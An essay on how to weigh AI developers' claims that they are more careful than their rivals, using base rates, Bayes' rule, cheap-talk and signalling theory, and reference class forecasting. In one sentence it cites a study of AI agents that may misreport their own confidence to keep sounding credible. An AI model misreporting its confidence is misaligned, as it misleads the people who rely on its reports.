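# AI developers' claims to be the careful exception, and how to weigh them against base rates

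## What do AI developers claim when they say they are the careful exception?

A self-exception claim is a developer's statement that a risky pattern in its industry does not apply to it because it is more careful. In artificial intelligence, such claims come mostly from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Several of them say that the technology could do catastrophic harm and that competition tempts companies to build it carelessly, yet they give their own care as part of the reason for building it.

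*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It says that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history, and it calls Anthropic's decision to develop AI anyway "a calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than with the frontier left to developers who care less about safety.

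Anthropic's bet makes sense only if someone will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, and if a less careful company would otherwise take its place at the frontier. Anthropic also concedes more than companies usually do. It writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that "many good, wise, and reasonable humans disagree" with its strategy. It describes commercial success as "central to our mission" because that success allows research on frontier models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. Anthropic does not promise in the passage about the bet that its care will be enough.

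### Other developers' versions

The form is older than Anthropic. On 11 December 2015 OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders wrote that human-level AI could damage society badly "if built or used incorrectly", and that when it came within reach the world would need a leading institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". They hoped to grow OpenAI into that institution. Rivals appear only by implication, as organisations with shareholders to please. (Anyone quoting such statements should date the copy. In MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), OpenAI's site has AI spread as widely "as is possible safely"; the launch post on the site now has only "as possible".)

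Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which he announced on 19 June 2024, according to Hetzner (2024) in Fortune. The company makes the boldest of the five claims. On its one-page site, it promises to advance capabilities at full speed "while making sure our safety always remains ahead", and says its business model keeps safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

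Google DeepMind's claims are milder. On an undated page about itself, the company describes a team working "to build the next generation of AI systems safely and responsibly", and the mission line printed with its *Finding humour in AI*, also undated, is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". The company does not call other developers careless in either statement. These are claims to be careful, and they become claims to be the exception only when a spokesperson adds a contrast with other developers.

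xAI, which Elon Musk launched in July 2023, had as its mission to "understand the true nature of the universe", as Metz and McBride reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (2023). The safety argument came from Musk in conversation: a "maximally curious AI", Musk said in remarks that TIME reported, "is going to be pro-humanity". That is a claim about a method, and the company's diligence hardly enters into it. By August 2026 even this had gone from the case Musk made to staff at Cursor, a company that SpaceX had just bought. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays a report in The Information that Musk told them AI would inevitably pass beyond human control, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build it before other companies did. (xAI had by then become part of SpaceX; Chu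 (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reports that it is to be renamed SpaceXSI.) Landymore finds the argument senseless and remarks that Musk does not even argue, as rivals like Anthropic do, that only his own company can be trusted to build AI safely. The report is second-hand, but it marks the edge of the subject. Wanting to be first is a different thing from claiming to be careful.

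### Four claims in one

A driver on a mountain road in winter might tell his passenger that people die on this road, but that she needn't worry because he is careful. She hears one reassurance, though he could mean any of four things by it.

A developer that calls itself the careful exception may be making a comparative claim, "we are more careful than our rivals", or a sufficiency claim, "our care is enough to keep the risk acceptable". The first can be true when the second is false, just as the most careful of all drivers can still slide off an icy road. The second can also be true without the first, since an average driver is safe enough on a dry, empty road. To check the comparative claim, a passenger would need the other drivers' records as well as her own driver's. Those records wouldn't help her check sufficiency, for which she would need to know how icy the road is.

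The durability claim is that a developer will stay careful even when care puts it at a disadvantage. A passenger weighing the same claim from a driver would want to know how he drives when he is an hour late and his employer keeps calling. How he drove the last time he was late tells her more about that than a quiet Sunday outing does. Driving the same way under pressure doesn't make him a good driver, since some people drive equally badly in all conditions.

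The last claim is about net effect, that "the world is safer because we take part". A developer could make the world safer by taking the place of a more reckless one, even if it is only averagely careful itself. It could also make the world more dangerous, however careful it is, if the added competition leads other developers to take more risks. Judging the claim requires evidence of what everybody else would have done if the developer had stayed out, which nobody can observe. In April 2023, when reports suggested that Musk would start an AI company, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote that a new major developer "will likely increase competitive pressures", in a passage that TIME quotes. That objection would apply even if the new company turned out to be the most careful of all.

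For AI developers, checking the comparative claim requires applying the same tests to several companies' models and practices. Checking the sufficiency claim requires measuring the danger itself and comparing it with an agreed level of risk, and setting that level is partly a political matter. The durability claim requires a record of decisions in which the company gave up money or position. The net-effect claim requires an estimate of how rivals and governments would have behaved without the company.

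The five statements differ in how many of these claims they contain. The table is an interpretation of the quoted passages, and some entries are debatable.

| Statement | Comparative | Sufficiency | Durability | Net-effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 (Askell and colleagues) | Yes: rivals may be "less focused on safety" | No | No; the authors name competition as a constraint | Yes, as a bet |
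| OpenAI, 2015 | Implied: no shareholders to serve | No; the outcome is "uncertain" | Implied by the non-profit structure | Yes: the world will need such an institution |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Implied by its "singular focus" | Yes: safety "always remains ahead" | Yes: the business model shields it | No |
| Google DeepMind, undated | No | Implied by "safely" | No | No |
| Musk for xAI, 2023 (TIME) | No | Yes, through the AI's curiosity | No | No |

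The gaps matter because listeners tend to fill them in. Someone who hears Anthropic's "calculated bet" and concludes that Anthropic has the risk under control has added the sufficiency claim themselves.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes being more careful than the alternatives from being careful enough. He credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture, though one he still thinks inadequate, and writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". For Mowshowitz, whether Anthropic is careful enough depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If that mainly takes operational excellence and people who care, he thinks Anthropic can probably do it. If it takes much more, "things look rather grim for everyone", and Anthropic's lead in carefulness makes little difference. Two people can therefore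 agree on every fact about Anthropic's conduct and still disagree about whether it is careful enough, because they disagree about how hard the problem is.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, makes much the same distinctions. CA23 credits Anthropic with models that are "obviously" better behaved in everyday ways than OpenAI's, and with probably improving some competitors' safety practices. CA23 therefore accepts a comparative claim and part of the net-effect claim, but still calls the strategy "deeply flawed". As CA23 understands it, Anthropic plans to race to build the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead over rivals to do safety research, and CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. These are two commentators' opinions, not measurements, but they show that a person can consistently praise a developer's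 relative care and still think that care falls short.

### From mission statements to promises

Outsiders can check very little in a mission statement, but developers also make more specific promises. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires the company to make or keep, such as a promise to let outside experts test each new model before its release. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Under such a policy, a company might commit that if a model can give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon, it will not release the model until particular protections are in place and working.

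These documents let others check a company's conduct against specific commitments. "We build responsibly" is compatible with nearly any conduct, but if a company has written down what it will do at a given point, others can see whether it does it. This helps mostly in assessing the durability claim. It helps less with sufficiency, because a company can follow a framework to the letter even if the framework's safeguards are too weak. The company can also usually change the policy, since it wrote it.

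### The inside view and the outside view

There are two ways to predict how a careful-sounding company will turn out. One, called the inside view, is to study the company's people, legal structure, plans, and reasons for expecting to succeed where others fail. The other, called the outside view, is to start from the record of similar cases.

Suppose that a hundred drivers who described themselves as careful crossed the mountain pass last winter, and six of them went off the road. The base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred among similar past cases, is six in a hundred. The hundred drivers are the reference class, the set of cases from which the rate comes. Our driver takes the inside view, judging the danger negligible because he has new tyres and twenty years' experience. But most of the hundred probably had decent tyres and long experience too, including some of the six. Someone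 taking the outside view starts at six per cent and adjusts only for a difference that is real and affects the risk. Snow chains should lower the estimate if none of the hundred had them, but feeling careful should not, since all hundred felt careful too.

When developers describe themselves, they rely almost entirely on the inside view, arguing from their own purpose, structure or method to a good result. OpenAI's founders reasoned in 2015 that research "free from financial obligations" could better focus on human benefit, and they expected that in the next few years they would spend only "a tiny fraction" of the $1 billion their funders had committed. Given those premises, the reasoning was sound. In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. An outsider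 in 2015 could not have foreseen the price of computing, but could have asked how earlier organisations set up to stand apart from commercial pressure had fared once their work became expensive. One company's history is not enough to give a base rate, because that requires a set of cases, which someone has to choose.

### Who has to judge, and what they are judging

People who must act on developers' claims about their own care need different parts of those claims. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers mostly needs the comparative claim, since it will buy from one of them. A regulator deciding whether to accept a company's own safety tests or require outside ones needs to know whether the company's care is sufficient, because being the safest of several unsafe products doesn't justify approval. Investors need to know whether that care will last, because they are buying into years of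 future conduct. This question is current because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document US law requires before a company offers its shares to the public. A researcher deciding whether to work for any frontier developer at all has to judge the net effect. Auditors and journalists determine what everyone else can treat as established.

An evaluator who believes a developer's false claim of exceptional care may miss a danger that outside checks would have caught. One who dismisses every such claim treats careful and careless companies alike, which gives developers less reason to spend money on care.

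Much of the public argument over these claims is about sincerity, with defenders vouching for the founders' character and critics pointing to the revenue. But a developer's sincerity doesn't determine whether its claims are right. A company that adopts strict testing only to win banks as customers is still testing strictly, while one that believes wholeheartedly in its safeguards may have measured them badly. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, grants that Anthropic believes in its commitment to safety, and argues that this belief gives the company license to "aggressively favor its business" and even to challenge the US government. If Thompson is right, sincerity may weaken a company's restraint as well as support it, because people who are sure of their good intentions have less reason to doubt that what helps the company helps everyone.

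A claim can be honest and accurate when it is made and still become false later. In December 2015, OpenAI's founders said the organisation was unconstrained by the need for a financial return. They may well have meant it, and it was accurate for a non-profit living on donations. It stopped being accurate once OpenAI took on investors who expected a return, though nobody need have lied at any point. An evaluator who had checked the founders' motives and the accounts in 2015 would probably have found the statement sincere and accurate, but would have learned little about whether it would still be true in 2019.

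## How much does the claim itself tell an evaluator?

An evaluator usually hears a company claim to be the careful exception, perhaps on its website or in a conversation with a job applicant, before seeing any evidence for it. Under probability theory, how much the claim should improve the evaluator's opinion of the company depends mostly on who else would have said the same thing.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

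Bayes' rule is the standard rule for changing a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the hypothesis is that a developer is careful in whatever sense the evaluator needs (for a regulator, careful enough to keep the risk acceptable), and the evidence is that the developer says it is. The odds before are the evaluator's odds on the hypothesis before hearing the evidence, and the odds after are what those odds should be afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and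 a ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis.

Suppose that 20% of developers are careful in the relevant sense, and that 95% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones claim to be careful. These figures are invented, and a realistic starting figure would have to come from past cases. Out of 100 developers, 19 careful ones and 64 careless ones make the claim, so 19 of the 83 claimants are careful. Hearing the claim therefore raises the probability that a developer is careful from 20% to about 23%. The increase is small because careful developers are only about 1.19 times as likely as careless ones to make the claim (a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80).

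If only 20% of careless developers made the claim, the likelihood ratio would be 4.75, and the probability that a claimant is careful would rise to about 54%, since there would be 19 careful claimants and 16 careless ones. Only the share of careless developers making the claim has changed; the wording and the share of careful developers using it are the same. An evaluator reading a mission statement should therefore ask how often a careless company would publish the same one.

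In every case in the table, the evaluator starts from a 20% belief. The table also shows what the evaluator should think of a developer that makes no such claim.

| Careful developers who claim it | Careless developers who claim it | Likelihood ratio of the claim | Belief after the claim | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 54% | 2% |
| 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% | 6% |
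| 95% | 95% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 16% | 43% |

In the second row, a developer gains three points by making the claim and loses fourteen by staying silent. A company that understood this would make the claim just to avoid standing out. As more of the careless companies do so, the situation moves toward the third row, where the claim gives an evaluator no evidence that a developer is careful.

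### Why careless developers make the claim too

An AI developer can claim to be responsible with little effort or expense, and it can gain a good deal if people believe it. Researchers who worry about AI prefer to work for a company that shares their concern. Customers and investors want a company that will avoid scandal, and a regulator who believes the claim may let the company run its own tests. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public ratings of their safety, particularly when reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. These rewards depend on what people believe about the company, so careless companies can get them as well as careful ones.

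Listeners may also accept such claims for weak reasons. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that safety claims about general-purpose AI became acceptable more because of the practices companies built around their safety tools than because of what the tools can do. One such tool is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Spelda and Stritecky say these practices help support the commercial development of systems that tests can only imperfectly show to be trustworthy.

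It is hard to measure how often careless developers claim to be the careful exception, because someone first has to decide which developers are careless. One suggestive case is xAI. Musk argued in 2023 that its approach would produce an AI friendly to humanity, but the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, later gave the company one of the three failing grades in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

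### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy for the speaker to make when it is false as when it is true. Such a statement can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) show when, using the example of a job applicant, Sally. She knows whether her ability is high or low, but the employer, Rayco, doesn't and thinks the two equally likely. Rayco has one demanding job and one undemanding job, and wants to match the job to her ability.

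In the first example, Sally, like Rayco, wants a job that matches her ability, because one that is too hard would make her miserable and one that is too easy would bore her. She has no reason to lie, so Rayco can ask her. In the second example, the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor performance, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would say "my ability is high" in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from hearing it. Rayco has only its starting belief to go on, and if it thinks high and low ability are equally likely, it does better by giving her the undemanding job. If Sally's ability is high, she loses a job she would have done well, and nothing she says can change that. A careful developer is in the same position when its careless rivals use the same language.

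Most real cases lie between full agreement and full conflict. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models these cases and shows that talk can carry more information the closer the two sides' preferences are. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's game theory course at MIT (2024) gives a version simple enough to work by hand. Suppose that developers' true care ranges from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that each developer would like the public to think it 0.1 more careful than it is. Exact reports can't last, because if the public took the figures at face value, every developer would add 0.1, and if the public subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, developers would add 0.2.

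Two vague messages can still be credible, one meaning "below 0.3" and the other "above 0.3". A listener who hears the lower message guesses the middle of its range, 0.15, and one who hears the higher message guesses 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like the public to guess 0.4. Both guesses miss that by 0.25, so it has no preference between the messages. Every developer below 0.3 does better with the lower message and every developer above it does better with the higher one, so none gains by lying. But if developers want to look 0.25 or more better than they are, their claims carry no information. The same holds when developers have the stronger incentive to look as careful as possible, whatever the truth.

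Dealing with the same public year after year should make a developer's claims more trustworthy, since a company caught exaggerating will be believed less next time, but it doesn't guarantee that they are. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a study of AI agents that may misreport their own confidence, draws on older economic work in which concern for reputation can lead someone to imitate a better type of speaker. A careless developer that expects to be around for years therefore has a reason to keep sounding careful.

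### Signalling, and when it fails

If talk is worthless, a careful developer can try to do something that a careless one would not find worth copying. The classic model is in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), where workers use education to show employers how productive they are. Half of them, say, produce 1 unit of value and half produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Education teaches nothing useful in this example, and an amount *y* of it costs the less productive workers *y* but the more productive ones only *y*/2, because they find studying easier.

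Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education would leave a less productive worker with 2 − *y\**, so she won't do it if *y\** is more than 1. It would leave a more productive worker with 2 − *y\**/2, which beats 1 as long as *y\** is less than 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study, and employers can infer productivity from education. This works only because the signal costs less productive workers more. If it cost both types the same, both would make the same choice and employers couldn't tell them apart.

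Both types of worker can also end up sending the same signal, an outcome called pooling. If the bar is 0.4, and employers pay the average wage of 1.5 to everyone who clears it and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker gains by studying, since 1.5 − 0.4 is 1.1, and so does a more productive one, who keeps 1.3. Everyone gets the diploma, so employers can't use it to tell who is productive. Spence notes that such requirements can still be stable. In this example, any single worker who skipped the diploma would be worse off.

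Safety frameworks could become a standard requirement that careful and careless developers both meet. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish such policies, four more joined later, and twelve companies had published one. Once most major developers have a framework, having one is weak evidence of care, though its contents may still be informative. Actions that would burden a careless developer much more than a careful one would be stronger evidence, but they are harder to find, and a mission statement doesn't qualify.

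### Why sincerity doesn't rescue the claim

Doubting a developer's claim to be careful needn't mean accusing it of lying. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signalling theory to AI companies and warns against equating what a signal means with what its sender intended, which would turn any doubt about the signal into an accusation of bad faith. Rosenstock holds that statements of ethical commitment can't show ethical intent unless the companies that make them also reliably behave ethically. This depends on how those companies behave as a group, so one honest company can't change it.

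If an evaluator could prove that a developer sincerely believes its own claim, the strength of that evidence would depend on how much more common sincerity is among careful claimants than careless ones. If 90% of careful claimants and 75% of careless ones are sincere, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, hardly better than that of the claim itself. If only 10% of careless claimants were sincere, the ratio would be 9, and sincerity would be strong evidence. The value of proving sincerity therefore depends on whether careless developers mostly know that they are careless.

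A developer's sincere belief that it is careful may tell an evaluator little about whether it is. Few people would found a company on the promise of careful AI while expecting to be careless, and those who thought the job couldn't be done safely would tend to stay out. The founders who remain mostly believe in their own care, whether or not they are right. Estimating how often they are mistaken requires evidence about how people judge themselves. Sincerity may still matter later, because a sincere company that discovers its tests are weak has a reason to fix them that a cynical one lacks.

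### Someone has to be the most careful

If five developers differ in care and each claims to be the most careful, one of them is right, as a defender of these claims may point out, but the other four are wrong. Because all five say the same thing, their claims don't help an evaluator identify which one is right, and each developer's chance of being the most careful remains one in five.

Outside comparisons help more, though they may not identify a single "most careful" company. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. That supports a claim that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, by the institute's criteria. It doesn't support a claim that Anthropic is careful enough, because a company can rank first even if every company in the group is reckless. *AI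 companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

Stelling and colleagues found a similar gap when they graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. The scores cover written commitments, not conduct, and a young field may naturally do badly on criteria taken from older ones. Still, every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, outsiders have little basis for judging a company's claim that its safeguards are sufficient.

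Ranking first is some evidence that a developer is careful enough. If five developers each had an independent 20% chance of being careful enough, the chance that at least one of them was would be 67%, and so would the chance for whichever developer a perfect ranking put first. But developers face the same competition and use similar methods, so their chances are hardly independent. If they all succeed or fail together, the top-ranked developer's chance is still 20%.

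### The opposite mistake

"They all say that" is a reason to give the claim little weight, but not to hold it against the developer who makes it. With a ratio of 1.19, the claim is still very weak evidence of care. It counts against a developer only if careless developers make it more often than careful ones do, as in the last row of the table. That could happen if, for instance, careful people hedge while careless ones boast, but anyone who believes this needs some evidence of the pattern.

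Economic theory may also underestimate how informative talk is. Farrell and Rabin think it is wrong to assume that cheap talk must be worthless, and say that people lie less than game theory suggests they should. They read bargaining experiments as suggesting that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. If the same is true of people who run companies, a few careless developers won't call themselves careful, and the ratio will stay slightly above 1.

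### Statements that do inform

Farrell and Rabin suggest starting from a statement's ordinary meaning and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" A developer wants people to think it is careful whether or not it is, so the general claim is weak evidence. A narrower claim can be stronger evidence if a careless developer would have trouble making it.

A specific claim helps an evaluator because it can turn out to be false. One example is "Outside testers had the final model for three weeks before release, and we published their report uncut." But Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept its word.

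Even a specific claim needs someone who can check it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that many of the details are confidential for good reasons and require expertise to interpret, and that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. They want independent auditors with access to non-public information. Until such auditors are common, a developer can make a precise claim about its internal practices with little risk of being caught if it's wrong, so the claim deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

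A promise is also more credible when there is a penalty for breaking it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts public commitments as costly signals when backing down would damage the speaker's political standing, reputation or finances. California's SB-53 fines large developers up to $1 million per violation of their own safety frameworks. That is little for a company that spends billions, and a developer can further lower its risk of being fined by promising less.

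Statements against the speaker's interest are informative for a different reason. Someone who wants to look better than they are gains nothing by pretending to be worse, so, as Wolitzky notes, a speaker can credibly confess to being the lowest type. Mixed statements can also be credible. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and doesn't care which one the buyer takes. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for both, but the seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a developer gives the listener some information when it says its protection against misuse is stronger than its protection against theft of its models, because it can't favor one without ranking the other lower.

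Anthropic's admission that a wiser civilization would approach AI more cautiously is only indirect evidence of how careful Anthropic is, because it is mostly about the world Anthropic works in. The admission looks like a statement against interest, and a company thinking only of its sales might well have left it out, but a frank tone can also win trust. If listeners start to reward that tone, careless developers can adopt it as easily as they adopted the language of responsibility. A statement such as "Our last model failed two of its safety tests, and here are the results" would be harder to imitate, because a careless developer might not have run the tests.

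## Which past cases should supply the base rate?

A developer's claim to be careful barely changes an evaluator's estimate, so the final estimate depends mostly on the starting one. The examples so far used an invented starting estimate of 20%. A real one has to come from a record of what happened to comparable companies. The usual way to build and use such a record is reference class forecasting, a step-by-step version of the outside view.

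In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once belonged to a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Everyone on the team wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He said that about 40% of them had given up, and that he couldn't think of one that had finished in less than seven years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

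The expert had known about the other teams all along. Until somebody asked, he hadn't thought of using them.

### The procedure, step by step

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky published the method in 1979. An earlier version, *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), uses the example of a publisher who wants to predict a book's sales. The publisher first picks a class, such as recent books of the same type, and then finds out how sales in that class were distributed. Suppose the average was 4,000 copies, and the publisher then reads the manuscript and has a hunch that it will sell 12,000.

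The fourth step is to estimate how good such hunches are. If the publisher could look at two manuscripts and correctly say which would sell more 80% of the time, Kahneman and Tversky score the hunches at 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, on a scale from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfect foresight. The last step is to move from the class average towards the hunch, but only by that fraction of the distance:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

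A publisher whose hunches were worthless should predict 4,000 for every book, however much some of them impressed.

The same arithmetic applies, loosely, to outcomes that either happen or don't. Suppose that 20% of comparable companies kept a safety promise once it became expensive, and that an auditor who has spent a month inside one company is 90% sure it will keep its own. If auditors can pick the promise-keeper out of a pair only 60% of the time, their score is 0.2 and the estimate should be 34%. If they can do it 80% of the time, their score is 0.6 and the estimate should be 62%. The auditor's confidence matters less than auditors' record of telling such companies apart, and auditors of AI developers have hardly begun to build one.

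Kahneman and Tversky also explain why plans look safer from the inside. A building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, no strikes and no freak weather. Each problem is unlikely, but if there are ten of them, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%. A developer's plan to stay careful likewise has to survive every funding round, every rival's launch and every change of leadership. The outside view accounts for these risks without anyone having to list them, because similar problems affected the past cases.

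Dan Lovallo and Kahneman rewrote the steps for managers in a 2003 *Harvard Business Review* article, which Collins quotes at length in *The outside view*. The film example at the end of the steps contains an error. With a hunch of $95 million, a class average of $40 million and a score of 0.6, it gives $62 million, because it subtracts 60% of the gap from the hunch instead of adding 60% of the gap to the average. The answer should be $73 million. Lovallo and Kahneman's most useful addition is an example about choosing the class. A manager planning an olefin plant with a new processing technology will think first of other olefin plants, but may get a better forecast from all chemical plants that used new technology, because the new technology may affect the outcome more than the product does.

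Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, brought the method into government. Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Britain's transport department and Treasury adopted reference class forecasting for large transport projects in 2004. In a comment on Lovallo and Kahneman's article, Flyvbjerg (2003) complained that they underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. In the later paper, Flyvbjerg treats honest optimism and deliberate distortion as two causes of the same error, and argues that the outside view avoids both by relying on actual outcomes. This is a large advantage for anyone judging a developer, who can use the record of past cases without first deciding whether the founders mean what they say.

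### How accurate it is

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method. Most head-to-head comparisons favoured it. For 420 completed public buildings in Turkey, adjusting the original estimates by the record of similar projects made them more accurate. In further work on those projects, the method did best before the design stage, and statistical models did better once detailed designs existed. In another comparison, it forecast construction costs more accurately than two standard techniques, but only when the new project closely resembled the old ones.

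Other studies found little or no benefit. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no urgent need for the method because the road administration's existing forecasts worked well enough. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest there may have been little error to remove. A researcher who followed one multi-billion-kroner public project in Denmark found that the method didn't improve the cost estimates at all. He or she concluded that a statistical correction can't do much when the people making and correcting the estimates are all involved in the politics of the project.

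A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have rejected some loss-making dams but also some worth building, and that the portfolio as a whole would have done no better economically. An evaluator who applies a low base rate to every AI developer will likewise reject some careful ones. How much that matters depends on who is judging. A regulator who wrongly demands outside tests makes a careful company spend some time and money, while a researcher who wrongly refuses a job there may lose years of useful work.

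Researchers also disagree about why projects overrun. Flyvbjerg argues that if honest mistakes were the cause, high and low forecasts would roughly cancel out, and better data would have improved forecasts over time. In seventy years of cost records, neither happened. Peter Love and other critics answer that complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human forecasting explain overruns better than bias does. They point out that some estimators are too pessimistic, and that estimators on big projects work in teams and may correct one another. Cantarelli and colleagues call the science "far from settled" and cite work that combines the two explanations.

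The dispute affects how far to adjust from the count of past cases, but not the count itself. Suppose most mission-driven companies loosened their safety promises after taking outside money. If they did so because their founders underestimated the cost of being careful, a developer whose plans have survived hostile review deserves a higher estimate than the others of its chance of keeping its promises. If investors forced the change, that review is irrelevant, and the developer would need real protection from its investors to justify the higher estimate.

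According to the review, project sponsors who expect an upward correction can lower their first estimate to offset it, so Cantarelli and colleagues recommend that a separate team apply the correction. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't choose the companies with which evaluators compare it. The review also cites an earlier survey that found no experimental, statistically validated research on reference class forecasting outside engineering. Nearly all the evidence for the method is about budgets and schedules. Using it to predict whether a company will keep its word is an extrapolation, but probably a better one than trusting the company's own forecast.

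### One developer, many classes

Suppose 60% of companies that signed a safety pledge kept it, 25% of developers founded on safety grounds stayed as careful as they had promised, and 40% of mission-driven companies held to their mission after taking large outside investments. (These figures are invented too.) A developer can belong to all three groups, but its chance of keeping its promises can't be 60%, 25% and 40% at once.

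Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, divides it into two questions. The first is what the true probability is, and Hájek thinks this question goes away once we accept that every probability is relative to some condition. There is one probability given that the company signed a pledge and another given that it took large investments, and the two don't conflict. The second is which of these probabilities should guide our beliefs and decisions, and Hájek concedes that this question remains.

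Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its modern form, recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. The narrowest class here is the companies that did all three things, but a class that narrow can have too few cases for reliable statistics. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the problem with the example of predicting a new book's sales. The class of all hardcover novels is large but too mixed. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but there are so few that the new one could easily sell more or less than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky think that books on the same topic may be the best compromise. A study of 52 projects described by Cantarelli and colleagues found the same trade-off: matching projects on more properties made forecasts more accurate but left fewer projects to match, which made the results less reliable.

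Past cases also have to be similar in whatever drives the outcome. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so researchers estimating the cost of one have recommended comparing it with other projects that were about as novel and complex. Whether an AI developer keeps its promises may well depend more on its need to raise billions of dollars than on the fact that it makes AI. If so, a hospital chain that converted to for-profit ownership could be a better guide than an AI start-up that never needed much money.

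Four classes look like serious candidates. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Candidate class | Size | Similarity to a frontier developer | Clarity of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of AI safety pledges | About twenty for the 2024 pledge | High: same technology, rivals and years | Good where a promise has a date and a definite action; many promises have not yet become costly |
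| Developers founded on safety grounds | A handful | Highest: same purpose as well as same technology | Poor: people dispute nearly every case |
| Firms in hazardous industries that promised self-restraint | Dozens, perhaps many more | Low in technology, fair in incentives | Fairly good: decades of accident and inspection records |
| Mission-driven companies after large outside investment | Possibly hundreds, but someone has to compile the list | Fair: same pressure from investors, different dangers | Mixed: a change of charter has a date, a change of priorities doesn't |

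The reference class most similar to a safety-minded frontier developer is also the smallest, and its outcomes are the most disputed. This is a problem because people use that class first. For example, someone who thinks Anthropic will turn out like OpenAI is relying on a single case from it.

### Define the outcome before counting

"Stayed careful" is too vague a standard for counting cases. For the durability claim, an evaluator might count a company as a success if it published a specific safety promise and later kept it, without first rewriting it, even though that meant giving up a launch date, a contract or an investment. Two people who disagree about AI companies could apply that definition to the same list and get nearly the same count.

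Some cases will still be hard to code. For example, coders could disagree about whether OpenAI broke its founding promise to be unconstrained by the need for financial return when it created its capped-profit company in 2019. A strict coder would say it did, while a lenient one would say the cap on returns preserved the substance of the promise. Either rule is defensible, but someone who chooses between them after seeing the totals can choose the one that gives the total they want, perhaps without noticing. Writing the rule down first, and having a second person code the cases without knowing the running total, removes most of that freedom.

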